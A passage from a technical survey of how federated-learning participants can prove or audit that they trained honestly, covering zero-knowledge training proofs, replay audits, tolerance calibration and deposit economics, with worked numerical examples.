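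The verifier checks all the equations together instead of one by one. The prover encodes its hidden values as polynomials so that all the equations hold only if certain polynomials are equal. It commits to the polynomials, and the verifier tests the equality at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree on at most one million points, so with a 254-bit prime, a false claim has less than a 1 in $10^{70}$ chance of passing.

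### What a neural network adds

A neural network layer with 100 inputs and 50 outputs needs 5,000 multiplications per example to make a prediction. Training needs another 5,000 to find how each weight affected the error, and usually 5,000 more to pass the error back to the previous layer. A proof of training has to cover all of them. Rizzini and colleagues estimate that proving one training step takes about 100 times as much work as proving a prediction, so the extra multiplications account for only part of the difference.

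Activation functions are harder to prove than multiplications. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which no short equation can do. The prover can supply a hidden bit $b$ and prove that $b(1-b)=0$, that the output is $v=bu$ for input $u$, and that neither $v$ nor $v-u$ is negative. For $u=-20$, $b=1$ would make $v$ negative, so only $b=0$ works. To prove that a number isn't negative, the prover usually splits it into bits or looks it up in a public table of allowed values.

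These lookups can take up most of the time. *Certified but Private* (2026) measured them in proofs about the guarantees of trained networks. With three layers of 20 neurons, lookups took 43.6 of the 45.1 seconds, while matrix multiplication took 0.35 seconds. With layers of 1,024 neurons, lookups still took 66 of the 107 seconds.

Other activations contain exponentials. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces such functions with polynomials from their Taylor series. For the sigmoid function, the first terms around zero are $\tfrac12+\tfrac{z}{4}-\tfrac{z^3}{48}$. At $z=1$ this gives 0.729, close to the true 0.731, but at $z=4$ it gives 0.17 instead of 0.98. The proof covers training with the polynomial, not the original function, so the specification has to state the polynomial and the range in which clients may use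 it.

Rounding needs fixed rules too. Xing and colleagues let each client choose how many decimal places to keep, so a client could keep only one, round an update of 0.04 down to zero and contribute nothing. With enough precision, rounding seems to do little harm. In *ZKSL*, Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a loan-default model inside their proof system and reached 99.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.9 per cent for ordinary training.

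### Joining hundreds of steps

Local training may take hundreds of steps, such as the 240 in the digit-recognition example, and the client can rarely prove them all at once. Xing and colleagues report that converting a simple gradient descent with 90 examples and 100 iterations into equations takes more than 100 gigabytes of memory. Their system, which Rizzini and colleagues call zkPPFL, splits training into identical pieces and proves each one separately, so a client can produce the proofs in parallel.

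The verifier then has to check that each piece starts where the previous one ended. Otherwise D could prove one honest step from the federation's model and another from a model it made up. Revealing the intermediate models would solve this but might leak patient data, so the client adds random masks to them. If the first step ends at 7 and the mask is 31, the verifier sees 38. The second step's masked starting value must also be 38, and a short additional proof shows that both steps used the same mask. These checks cover the model's parameters but not the records. Xing and colleagues only aim to show that a client used "some local data", so D could use a different invented record in every piece.

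ZKSL also splits each step by layer. The client commits to the values that pass from one layer to the next and proves all layers in parallel, and the verifier checks that neighbouring proofs refer to the same commitments. The parties can keep training for up to $K$ rounds before checking the proofs, and if a proof fails, they go back up to $K$ rounds. In a test with a small image network, delaying the checks by one round cut the time per round from 2.75 to 1.39 seconds, and delaying them by two rounds cut it to 1.27.

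### What the verifier learns

The verifier knows the specification, the round's starting model, the root of D's registered dataset and a commitment to D's update. From a valid proof, it learns only that D knows records under that root and an update matching that commitment, and that running the specified training on the starting model with those records produces that update. The verifier doesn't see the records, the intermediate models or the update.

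The proof must show that the client knows a correctly trained update and a value of $r$ that match its commitment, because showing that they exist proves nothing about the training. With the commitment $g^x h^r$, every possible update $x$ matches the same commitment for some $r$, so even D's commitment to 1.0 matches the correctly trained update of 0.2. But D can't find the $r$ that goes with 0.2 unless it can solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible, so it can't prove that it knows it. Training proofs therefore need a stronger form of soundness than the basic definition, and cryptographers call systems that have it "arguments of knowledge".

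The proof doesn't show whether the update improves the model or where the training took place. D could give its data to a contractor to train the model and write the proof, and the proof would be just as valid.

### Randomness that the client cannot choose

Most training involves random choices, and a proof can by mistake let the party being checked pick them. Under Zheng and colleagues' definition, a party has computed correctly if *some* choice of randomness produces its output from the committed data. The party can therefore search for a choice that gives an output it likes. Hospital A's four patients have the values 0.7, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.2. If A may pick which two patients form the batch, it can get any of several updates from 0.75 to 1.25, each with a valid proof.

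A federation can prevent this in four steps:

1. Before the round, each client commits to a secret number $s$.
2. Once all the commitments are in, the federation publishes a random number $b$ that nobody could have predicted.
3. Each client hashes $s$ and $b$ together with its name and the round number, and uses the result to draw its batches and its privacy noise.
4. The client proves that it made these draws correctly, as part of the training proof.

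The client can't steer the result because it fixed $s$ before it saw $b$. The server doesn't know $s$, which prevents it from reproducing the noise and undoing the privacy protection. For example, if D adds noise of 0.3 to an update of 0.2 and sends 0.5, a server that knew both numbers could subtract 0.3 and recover the 0.2.

The number $b$ shouldn't come from the server alone, since a server working with D could choose a $b$ that suits D. The five hospitals could each commit to a number, reveal it, and add the numbers modulo 100. Whoever reveals last still has some influence. If the other four numbers add up to 64 and E's is 20, E knows the result will be 84. If it would prefer 64, it can pretend its computer has crashed. The hospitals can prevent this by secret-sharing their numbers beforehand, so that the other four can reconstruct E's. For the same reason, a client that misses a round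 after seeing its draw shouldn't get a new one.

VerifBFL, a blockchain system, generates its noise with a verifiable random function. The client applies a secret key to an agreed input, and there is only one possible output for each key and input. The client has to register its key before it knows the input, because otherwise it could try many keys and keep the one with the best output.

Privacy noise must also be expressed as equations. One simple method adds up 64 random bits, subtracts 32 and multiplies the result by 0.025, which gives noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the bits are drawn at random, D would get the 0.8 it needs to turn 0.2 into 1.0 only if all 64 came up as 1, a chance of about 1 in $2\times10^{19}$. The federation's privacy calculation must use this distribution instead of the usual bell curve.

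A client might also want to add too little noise, because its update then stays more accurate. Doing so exposes its own patients. If the clients' noise is meant to protect the published total jointly, adding too little also weakens the protection for other clients' patients.

### What federated systems have proved

Korneev and Ramon found three early systems with almost the same design. Clients prove their local training with Groth16, a proof system known for very short proofs, and a program on a blockchain checks the proofs and aggregates the updates. One system trains a linear regression, another a simple neural network, and the third, Federify, a naive Bayes classifier.

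Federify's training is unusually easy to prove because it doesn't need gradient descent. The classifier learns only the average and variance of each measurement in each class. For hospital A's four values, the sum is 4.0 and the sum of squares is 4.26, so the average is 1.0 and the variance is 4.26/4 − 1 = 0.065. Proving this calculation takes one pass over the data. Federify's proof also covers the encryption of the update, and clients can prove how far their model lies from the global one.

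The neural network that zkPPFL trains is also tiny. It classifies iris flowers and trains on 75 examples for 1,200 iterations, which makes 90,000 examples, counting repeats. Rizzini and colleagues list 90 seconds for proving and 26 for checking, but could not separate the checking time by round. Xing and colleagues assume that clients are lazy and curious but won't do harm without a reward, so their security argument covers free-riders better than saboteurs.

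ZKSL handles larger networks in a different kind of federation, vertical federated learning, in which the parties hold different information about the same people. For example, a bank may know loan applicants' salaries, an insurer may know their claims, and a lender may know who repaid. The bank and the insurer each turn their data into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and send it to the lender. The lender completes the prediction, compares it with the repayment records and returns the gradients that the others need. Each party proves that it did its own part of the computation correctly, including that its new parameters equal the old ones minus the step size times the gradient. These proofs matter more here than among the five hospitals, because parties with different kinds of data can't compare their updates.

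Zheng and colleagues assume that any of the parties may be malicious and may collude, but that someone else has checked that the data is authentic. With eight graphics processors, their proofs for one round took about 2.4 seconds for LeNet, a small image network, and 11 seconds for VGG11, a larger one, in total for both parties. Without graphics processors, the same proofs took 14 and 101 seconds.

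### Training proofs outside federated learning

Proofs of ordinary, centralised training have reached larger models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) traces zero-knowledge proofs of training to Garg and colleagues, who proved the training of a logistic regression model. Kaizen extended the idea to deep networks by combining the proofs of many training steps into one. ZKAudit lets a model's owner prove the training once and later prove each answer to an auditor's questions about the data or the model. Confidential-DPproof also proves that the trainer added the promised privacy noise.

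The table's figures for zkPPFL and Federify come from Rizzini and colleagues, those for ZKSL come from Zheng and colleagues, and those for the other four come from *zkLLMPoT* by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026). The hardware differs, so only large differences between the figures mean much.

| System | Model | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPPFL | Linear regression | 50 s | 1.5 s | 5 KB |
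| zkPPFL | Small neural network | 90 s | 26 s | 5 KB |
| Federify | Naive Bayes | Not reported | Over 0.9 million gas (Ethereum's unit of computation) | 22 KB |
| ZKSL | LeNet, 61,500 parameters | 12 s per step | 5–6 ms per party | Constant for PLONK, its proof system |
| ZKSL | VGG11, 1.4 million parameters | 214 s per step | 7 ms per party | Constant for PLONK |
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,000 parameters | 600 s | 30 s | 350 MB |
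| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million parameters | 328 s per step | 6 ms | 9 KB |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10.1 million parameters | 882 s per step | 0.13 s | 1.63 MB |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression, 41,000 parameters | 100 hours | 100 hours | None, since the verifier takes part throughout |

Proofs are quick to check in the newer systems, but the proving times are for a single training step. If a hospital trained Kaizen's network for 240 steps, it would need about 59 hours to prove one round, and fifty rounds would take four months. Proving time also grows with batch size. LeNet's 12 seconds are for a batch of two images, and a batch of eight took 49 seconds, or about six seconds per image. At that rate, 20 passes over 600 images would take 20 hours to prove. Five hospitals with good hardware might accept that for a small model, but they would be unlikely to accept the proving time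 for a large one.

A client can reduce how much it has to prove by training fewer weights. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), it freezes a large language model and trains only small matrices added to it. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, LoRA with rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which describes the system by Akgul and colleagues discussed above, applies training proofs to LoRA. Its proof sizes of under 250 KB per step and 3 MB per pass over the data are targets, not measurements. The proof still has to cover the frozen weights because they are used in every prediction.

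### Proofs of accuracy and other proxies

VerifBFL's clients prove their model's accuracy instead of the training steps. Rizzini and colleagues report that a proof for a digit-recognition network took 82 seconds to generate and 0.64 seconds to check. These times are not comparable with those for training proofs, because an accuracy proof covers only the model's predictions.

An accuracy proof would not stop every free-rider. If the threshold is 90 per cent and the model D receives already reaches 93 per cent, D can return it unchanged and pass.

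*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each client's model with a benchmark model, which the server trains on a small clean dataset and sends to all clients. Each client proves how similar its model is to the benchmark, and only the clients with the highest scores upload their models. This saves bandwidth, but D could get a perfect score by submitting the benchmark itself. The check is reasonable under the paper's assumption that clients train honestly, or that a separate proof makes them do so.

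zkLLMPoT is named as a zero-knowledge proof of training, but it too proves a proxy. The trainer commits to a finished language model, the auditor then chooses test sentences, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. Because the trainer commits first, it can't adjust the model to the test. A federation could use the same order for its own accuracy checks. Liang and colleagues estimate the proving time at 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, by adding up benchmarks of the individual operations on artificial inputs. The time doesn't depend on the number of training steps, because the proof doesn't cover them. This is probably the better proof for a buyer who only wants to know how well a model performs, but a federation can't use it to check whether D did its work.

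### Choosing a proof system

A builder who wants to prove training has to choose among dozens of proof systems. Korneev and Ramon argue that fast checking matters most in a federation, because each client proves only its own work but may have to check every other client's. They want the checking time and proof size to grow at most logarithmically with the size of the computation. The table compares five systems for a computation with $m$ basic operations and a public input of length $N$.

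| System | Set-up | Parameter size | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Trusted, new for each program | $m$ | $m\log m$ | $N$ | Constant |
| PLONK | Trusted, reusable | $m$ | $m\log m$ | $N$ | Constant |
| Bulletproofs | No secrets | $m$ | $m$ | $m$ | $\log m$ |
| SuperSonic | No secrets | Constant | $m\log m$ | $\log m$ | $\log m$ |
| Dew | No secrets | Constant | $m^2$ | $\log m$ | Constant |

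Dew looks ideal until one reaches the proving column. For a million operations, $m\log m$ is about 20 million, while $m^2$ is a trillion.

A trusted set-up creates the public parameters from a secret number, and anyone who keeps that secret can forge proofs. In zkPPFL, the party that publishes the training task runs the set-up alone, so it could forge a proof in any hospital's name, and the other hospitals have to trust it. The protocol as written also sends the secret to the clients. That may be a slip in the notation, but an implementation that followed it literally would let D forge a proof of any claim. ZKSL uses a joint set-up, which is secure as long as at least one contributor deletes its share. If all five hospitals contribute, each can ensure this by deleting its own.

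Korneev and Ramon see no need for reusable parameters, because the federation agrees on its model in advance. That holds as long as the training rule stays the same. If the hospitals expect to change the batch size or add a layer, PLONK's reusable set-up lets them do so without a new ceremony each time.

Recursion can keep the evidence short for any number of steps. The client proves the first step, then proves the second step together with the statement that the first proof was valid, and so on, until the verifier has a single proof to check. Newer systems such as Nova avoid most of the work of proving that a proof is valid by folding two claims into one. To fold the claims $a_1=b_1$ and $a_2=b_2$, the verifier picks a random $r$ and checks only that $a_1+ra_2=b_1+rb_2$. If the claims are 3 = 3 and 5 = 6, then $r=4$ gives 23 on one side and 27 on the other, so the check fails. Claims that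 involve multiplication need an extra correction term.

In 2024, Korneev and Ramon knew of no study of efficient recursion in federated learning. VerifBFL has since used recursion, through Nova, to prove accuracy and aggregation but not training. Recursion reduces the verifier's work, but the client still has to process every step.

### How many steps to put in one proof

Without recursion, the client has to decide how much computation to put into each proof. Larger groups mean fewer proofs but larger public parameters. Korneev and Ramon calculated the group size that needs the least storage. Training consists of $n$ repetitions of the same circuit, which is the list of equations for one unit of work, and $c$ is the size of that circuit. Each proof covers $k$ circuits. In systems such as Groth16 and PLONK, the parameters grow in proportion to $kc$ and every proof has the same size, so the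 total storage is

$$\delta(k) = ack + \frac{nb}{k},$$

where $ac$ is the parameter storage per circuit and $b$ is the size of a proof. The derivative is

$$\delta'(k) = ac - \frac{nb}{k^2}.$$

It is zero when $k^2 = nb/(ac)$, which gives

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{nb}{ac}}.$$

The second derivative, $2nb/k^3$, is positive, so this is a minimum. At this point the parameters and the proofs take up equal space.

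Take $n=1{,}000{,}000$ circuits, roughly what five hospitals produce in 833 rounds of 240 steps. Let each proof have 200 bytes and let the parameters take 2 MB per circuit. Then

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1{,}000{,}000\cdot 200}{2{,}000{,}000}} = \sqrt{100} = 10.$$

With one circuit per proof, the parameters take 2 MB and the proofs 200 MB, for a total of 202 MB. With ten circuits per proof, the parameters and the proofs take 20 MB each, for a total of 40 MB. With a hundred, the parameters take 200 MB and the proofs 2 MB, so the total is again 202 MB.

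The result depends on which copies of the parameters the builder counts. If each of the five hospitals stores its own copy, $ac$ rises to 10 MB and $k$ falls to about 4.5. Since $k$ must be a whole number between 1 and $n$, the builder compares the two nearest values, and here groups of four and five both need 90 MB. Memory may force a smaller group than the formula gives, because the client has to hold the whole group in memory while proving it. The formula doesn't apply to systems with constant parameter size, such as SuperSonic, where putting everything in a single proof takes the least storage.

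### How a false claim can still pass

A sound proof system guarantees only that the equations it receives are satisfied, and those equations can be wrong. In the gradient step at the start of this section, the remainder $R$ had to lie between 0 and 999. If a programmer forgets this condition, D can set $W'=15$ and $R=-8000$, and the equation still balances, since 15,000 − 8,000 = 7,000. D can then prove its invented update of 1.0 without breaking any cryptography. Tests with honest inputs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because honest clients choose the correct remainder anyway. Reviewers have to check, for every hidden value, whether the equations leave the prover a choice.

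Another weakness is that a party who knows the random challenges in advance can cheat. ZKSL, for example, has to check that a party took the right row from a table of embeddings. To save work, it multiplies each entry in the row by a random number and compares only the sums. If the random numbers are 2, 5 and 7, the row (3, 1, 4) gives 39. A party who knew these numbers in advance could use the row (8, −1, 4), which also gives 39, but one who didn't would have a negligible chance of passing with a wrong row.

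Most systems use the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces the verifier's challenges with hashes, as can be done in the Schnorr proof. The usual security argument treats the hash function as truly random. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that this argument can fail for a standard proof system based on the GKR protocol, which checks layered computations. For any hash function, an attacker can build a circuit for which the verifier accepts a proof of a false result. The attacker can also take an existing circuit and build another that computes the same function but lets them "prove" any output.

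The attacker has to choose the circuit. D can't do this if the federation has already fixed the circuit, but a dishonest server or software supplier could. Testing the circuit on examples wouldn't expose the attack, because the circuit computes the right function. The hospitals have to inspect its construction or generate it themselves from the specification. The circuit in the attack evaluates the same hash function that produces the challenges, so reviewers can look for that function. Recursive proofs make this harder, because their circuits often include it for legitimate reasons. Among the training systems, Kaizen uses GKR-style proofs. Groth16 doesn't need the Fiat–Shamir method, but zkPPFL uses Fiat–Shamir for the short proofs that link its pieces.

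The security of the proofs also depends on mathematical problems that might turn out to be easier to solve than expected. Groth16 and ZKSL's version of PLONK use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. Structured lattice problems are one possible replacement, but cryptographers are still studying how well they resist quantum computers.

If somebody broke the elliptic curves, D could forge new proofs, but old Groth16 proofs would still not reveal patient records, because their secrecy doesn't depend on the curves being hard to break. Federify's encrypted updates would become readable, because their secrecy does depend on that. Proofs made before the break would still count as evidence only if the federation could show when it received them, for instance from a reliably dated log. A federation that needs evidence to last for decades can use a proof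 system built only on hash functions, though its proofs are larger.

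## Re-running a random sample of the training

With a zero-knowledge proof, the client has to prove every training step. A verifier could instead pick a few of hospital D's steps at random and run them again, which takes only ordinary computation. The client then does little beyond its normal training. However, the verifier will miss any deviation in a step it doesn't repeat, and it needs a way to use D's records without reading them.

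### Commit first, draw afterwards

The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, each client commits to its records, in the order in which it will use them.
2. After each training step, it commits to the result.
3. The federation then draws the steps to check at random.
4. For each of these, the client makes the inputs available. The verifier checks them against the commitments, repeats the step and compares the results.

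Suppose D submits its invented 1.0 in round 4 and that round is in the random sample. The verifier starts from the round's model, trains on D's committed records, gets 0.2 instead of 1.0, and rejects the update.

The draw must come after D has sent its number and committed to its records. If D knew before the round that nobody would check it, it could invent a number without risk. If it could replace its records after the draw, it could look for some that give 1.0. The hospitals should make the draw jointly, as with the randomness in training, so that the server can't spare a client it is working with. They also have to treat a refusal to open the inputs as a failed audit, because otherwise D could avoid the audit by disconnecting whenever the draw picked it.

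### Why honest results differ

Two honest machines can get different results from the same step, because computers round to a limited number of digits and the order of addition can change the result. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.04 to 10.0, it rounds 10.04 back to 10.0, and adding another 0.04 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.08, and the total of 10.08 rounds to 10.1.

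A graphics processor (GPU) splits a large sum among thousands of threads, and different GPU types split it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, data order and random seed. Runs on the same type could match exactly, but runs on different types drifted apart into substantially different models. A verifier must therefore either make the results identical or accept small differences.

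### Making the results identical

Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer and the auditor calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after every layer. Differences between their results start in the last digits, so rounding removes most of them. A difference remains when the two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. If both round to tenths and the trainer gets 0.2501 while the auditor gets 0.2499, the trainer ends up with 0.3 and the auditor with 0.2. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded up, and the auditor then rounds up too.

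The trainer records a rounding direction only for values near a rounding boundary, because copying the direction for other values can cause errors. If the trainer gets 0.2001 and the auditor gets 0.1999, both round to 0.2. But the trainer rounded down to get 0.2, and an auditor who also rounded down would get 0.1.

With this method, the results matched exactly for ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log for ResNet-50 took up 96 MB per step, which would be 23 GB for a round of 240 steps. The auditor needed only about 25 of the log's entries per step, however. Training and auditing one step of VGG-11, an image network, took 6 seconds, compared with the 22 minutes Srivastava and colleagues cite for a zero-knowledge proof.

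A dishonest trainer could choose the recorded directions to suit itself. With 20 borderline values, it could pick from about a million slightly different models. But all of them would be trained on the specified data with the specified settings, so it could not plant a backdoor of its choice this way. The models would also differ from each other less than models from two honest runs with different data orders.

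Each party stores hashes of its intermediate models in a Merkle tree. If the parties dispute the result of a long run, they search the trees for the first model whose hashes differ, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 models. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that model and the one before it.

Software can also perform the additions in a fixed order. *Verde* (2025) does this with a library called RepOps, which made training a one-billion-parameter Llama model take 1.6 times as long. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose entire pretraining run gives bit-for-bit identical results on CPUs and on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs. Anyone can re-run any step on a home computer, but the main matrix multiplications run several times slower than in standard software.

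An exact comparison detects any cheating by D in an audited step, but these methods require the auditor to see the training data. The developers of Open-1B could publish theirs, but hospitals can't publish patient records. A hospital might let an inspector re-run the chosen steps on its premises. If it can't, the verifier needs a protected form of computation, which usually reintroduces numerical differences.

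### Proof-of-learning and the room inside a tolerance

An early attempt to tolerate such differences failed. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that a trainer keep a log containing copies of the model saved at intervals and a list of the data used. A verifier re-runs some of the intervals and accepts each one if the result is close enough to the saved model. To save work, it starts with the intervals in which the model changed most, assuming that a fake log would contain unusually large jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model.

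In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported that forging a proof could take much less computation than the training itself. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce one of these attacks and that another worked only with lax settings, such as letting the model differ by 10 per cent after 100 steps. But they found other attacks that worked across settings and took even less computation. A forger could hide invented steps inside the tolerance. Because the verifier chose which steps to check by a known rule, a forger could also steer it towards steps that would pass. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training behaves, and named commitments as a promising direction.

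A federation is better placed to resist these attacks. The forger has a finished model and invents a training history for it, whereas D has to start each round from the model everyone received and use records it registered beforehand. D also can't predict which steps will be checked, because they are drawn at random after the commitments are made. The tolerance is still a weakness, so its size matters.

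*TAO* (2025), a method for checking neural-network computations outside federated learning, sets a separate tolerance for each operation because a worst-case limit for a whole deep network would be too loose to be useful. Two parties who disagree use limits measured on different processors to narrow the dispute to one operation, then apply the worst-case limit only to that operation. Preparing for such a dispute added about 0.3 per cent to the running time of Qwen3-8B, a language model.

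### OPFL: replay without seeing the records

*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies replay to federated learning using multi-party computation. A committee repeats the client's training step on data split among its members, so no member sees the records.

Each client first pays a deposit and registers a Merkle root of its ordered training batches. In every round, it takes one gradient step on its own GPU, publishes a commitment to the gradient and splits the gradient among the committee. The committee checks every gradient against its commitment and then draws a random sample to replay. For a sampled round, the client also splits its batch among the members. The members check the batch against the root, repeat the step and reveal only whether the client passed.

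A client that fails the check loses its deposit, and its gradient is left out of the average. The committee passes on the same pieces of the gradient for aggregation, so D can't have one gradient checked and another averaged.

This guarantee assumes that the committee's members follow the protocol and that not too many of them pool their pieces to read the data. The implementation uses three parties and protects against members who try to learn the data while following the protocol, but not against members who break it. If the hospitals served as their own committee, a member that broke the protocol might pass a bad update or make an honest hospital fail the check.

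### Calibrating the tolerance

Multi-party computation represents numbers differently from a GPU, so the two gradients never match exactly. Su and colleagues measure the difference by running honest training steps in both environments before the federation starts. If $G^{\mathrm{GPU}}_s$ and $G^{\mathrm{MPC}}_s$ are the two gradients in calibration step $s$, the difference in coordinate $j$ is

$$\Delta_{s,j}=\left|G^{\mathrm{GPU}}_{s,j}-G^{\mathrm{MPC}}_{s,j}\right|.$$

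A single limit on the largest difference would let an attacker shift every coordinate by that amount. OPFL therefore also limits the quantiles of the differences. Let $Q_s(q)$ be the value that a share $q$ of the differences in step $s$ does not exceed, so that $Q_s(0.5)$ is the median. The limits are

$$B_q=\alpha\,\max_s Q_s(q),\qquad B_\infty=\alpha_\infty\,\max_s\max_j \Delta_{s,j},$$

where the safety factors $\alpha$ and $\alpha_\infty$ lie between 3 and 6. OPFL uses 21 quantiles from 2 to 98 per cent, and sets similar limits for the differences relative to the size of the gradient.

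Suppose the honest differences in a five-parameter model are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 9 millionths. A safety factor of 3 sets the limits at 6 millionths for the median and 27 millionths for the largest difference. An attacker who shifts every parameter by 20 millionths stays below the second limit, but the update fails because the median is about 20 millionths.

Too little calibration makes the limits too tight. Su and colleagues calibrated the limits for BERT, a language model, on short texts. With 20 calibration steps, the check rejected 32 per cent of honest steps on texts twice as long. With 50 calibration steps it rejected 4 per cent, and with 100 it rejected none. The limits from 100 steps also produced no false rejections on another dataset or another GPU, and 100 steps were also enough for LeNet and Qwen3.

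The attack tests described below can't rule out that the check occasionally fails honest work. It passed all of the roughly 1,600 honest steps for each model, but a true error rate of 0.2 per cent could still produce that result. In a run of 1,000 rounds with a 10 per cent audit rate, each client faces about 100 audits, so at that error rate an honest client would have an 18 per cent chance of failing at least one. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the error rate per audit would have to be below about 0.01 per cent. A federation should therefore let a client appeal before it loses its deposit.

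### Tests against attackers

Su and colleagues tested the check on a LeNet with 431,000 parameters, BERT-Base with 110 million and a Qwen3 model with 600 million. They trained all of LeNet but used LoRA to train only the last two layers of the language models. In the first test, the attacker used old gradients, reversed gradients, gradients multiplied by 5 or 10, or gradients computed with false labels. The check stopped all these attacks without rejecting an honest step.

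Re-running can catch false labels only if the client changes them after committing to its data. In the test, the attacker committed to the correct labels and then trained on false ones, so the replay gave a different gradient. If hospital B relabels its scans before committing to them, its training still passes the check, as it would with a proof of training. Su and colleagues do not aim to stop this kind of data poisoning and leave it to filters or trust-based defences.

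In the second test, the attacker knew the model, the limits and the gradient from the replay. It looked for a change to its own gradient that would turn a correct prediction into a wrong one and still pass the check. The size of the change ranged from 1 per cent of the gradient's length to ten times its length. Su and colleagues ran the same attack against rules from RoFL, EIFFeL and RiseFL, systems that check the size of hidden updates. The table shows the highest success rate across these sizes of change, in per cent, over 200 cases per model.

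| Acceptance rule | What it limits | LeNet | BERT | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100 | 90 | 35 |
| RoFL, $L_2$ | Length of the gradient | 90.5 | 33.5 | 7 |
| RoFL, $L_\infty$ | Largest value in the gradient | 99.5 | 37.5 | 32 |
| EIFFeL | Distance from a reference gradient | 89.5 | 32 | 7 |
| RiseFL | Length, tested by random projections | 98.0 | 34.5 | 12.4 |
| OPFL | Distance from the replayed gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |

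The size checks helped against the largest changes. When the change was ten times as long as the gradient, EIFFeL's rule cut the attack's success rate on LeNet from 100 to 13 per cent. When the change was only as long as the gradient, the attack succeeded 57 per cent of the time with or without a size check.

The comparison favours OPFL because it assumes that the committee audits every step. At an audit rate of 1 per cent, the strongest attack on LeNet would get through 99 per cent of the time, more often than against EIFFeL's rule, which applies to every update. OPFL relies on the deposit to deter attackers in the steps it doesn't audit. Su and colleagues also reimplemented the other systems' rules instead of running the full systems, and set the size limits from the first 100 honest gradients.

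The tests covered single steps, in which the attacker's gradient changed the model directly without being averaged first. They do not show what an attacker could achieve by staying inside the tolerance for a whole run. If the tolerance let D shift its update by 0.001, D could move the five-hospital average by 0.0002 per round. Over 1,000 rounds, these shifts could total at most 0.2, provided the other hospitals' training doesn't correct them.

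### What replay costs

Su and colleagues estimated the time for a case in which five clients train a LeNet with 61,700 parameters for 1,000 rounds, with one example per step, which gives 5,000 gradients to check. They extrapolated the figures for ZKSL, the system based on zero-knowledge proofs, from its paper.

| Method | Verification and aggregation |
|---|---|
| ZKSL, faster version | 12,190 s |
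| Multi-party computation for every step | 1,920 s |
| OPFL, 10 per cent audited | 192 s |
| OPFL, 5 per cent audited | 96 s |
| OPFL, 1 per cent audited | 19 s |

At 1 per cent, OPFL is 625 times faster than ZKSL on these figures. But the times come from different hardware, and Su and colleagues present them as a cost analysis, not a strict comparison of speed. ZKSL also gives a different assurance, because it proves every step and doesn't rely on a committee.

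The times leave out set-up, calibration, communication and commitments. The last two could be substantial, because the committee has to use multi-party computation to check the commitment to every gradient, however few steps it replays.

For a model this small, the hospitals might not need to sample. Checking all 5,000 gradients took an estimated 32 minutes, which is probably acceptable for a training run that lasts days. Sampling matters more for larger models, where each replay takes longer.

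The estimate also assumes one training step per client per round. If each hospital takes 240 steps before sending its update, it has to commit to the model after every step, and the committee samples from those commitments. At a 1 per cent audit rate, the committee has a 91 per cent chance of catching a client that fakes all 240 steps, but a 1 per cent chance of catching one that fakes only the last.

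### Audit rates and deposits

Suppose D skips the training in 100 of 1,000 rounds. If the committee audits each round independently with probability $p$, the chance that it catches D at least once is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^{100}.$$

At $p=0.01$ this is 63 per cent. To make cheating unprofitable, the deposit has to outweigh what D saves. Su and colleagues allow a 1 per cent chance that an honest client loses its deposit by mistake. Cheating therefore raises D's risk only by $P-0.01$. With a safety margin of 10 per cent, the deposit as a multiple of D's gain is

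$$S=\frac{1.1}{P-0.01}.$$

The table compares 100 bad rounds with a single one.

| Audit rate | Chance of catching 100 bad rounds | Deposit | Chance of catching one bad round | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 1.76 times the gain | 1% | No finite amount |
| 5% | 99.4% | 1.12 times | 5% | 27.5 times |
| 10% | 99.997% | 1.11 times | 10% | 12.2 times |

For one bad round at an audit rate of 1 per cent, the formula divides by zero. It is slightly too pessimistic because it ignores the risk that a client that cheats once may also fail by mistake in its honest rounds. With that risk included, cheating raises the client's chance of losing the deposit from 1 to 1.99 per cent, and the required deposit is about 111 times the gain.

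A free-rider gains little from skipping one round. If skipping 100 rounds saves D 10,000 euros, skipping one saves 100. At a 10 per cent audit rate, the deposit needed against 100 skipped rounds is about 11,100 euros, far more than the roughly 1,200 needed against one. A deposit based on the computing costs therefore works well against free-riders.

### Attacks that need only one round

A poisoner's gain does not depend on computing costs. If corrupting the model once is worth a million euros to somebody, a 10 per cent audit rate would require a deposit of about 12 million. Like other penalties, the deposit would not deter an intruder or an attacker with no interest in money.

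An attacker can do serious harm in a single round if the server uses a plain average. The attacker can also wait until the last round, when no honest training follows to undo the damage. At a 1 per cent audit rate, such an attack has a 99 per cent chance of reaching the model, and the attacker can lose a deposit only for an attack that an audit has already kept out.

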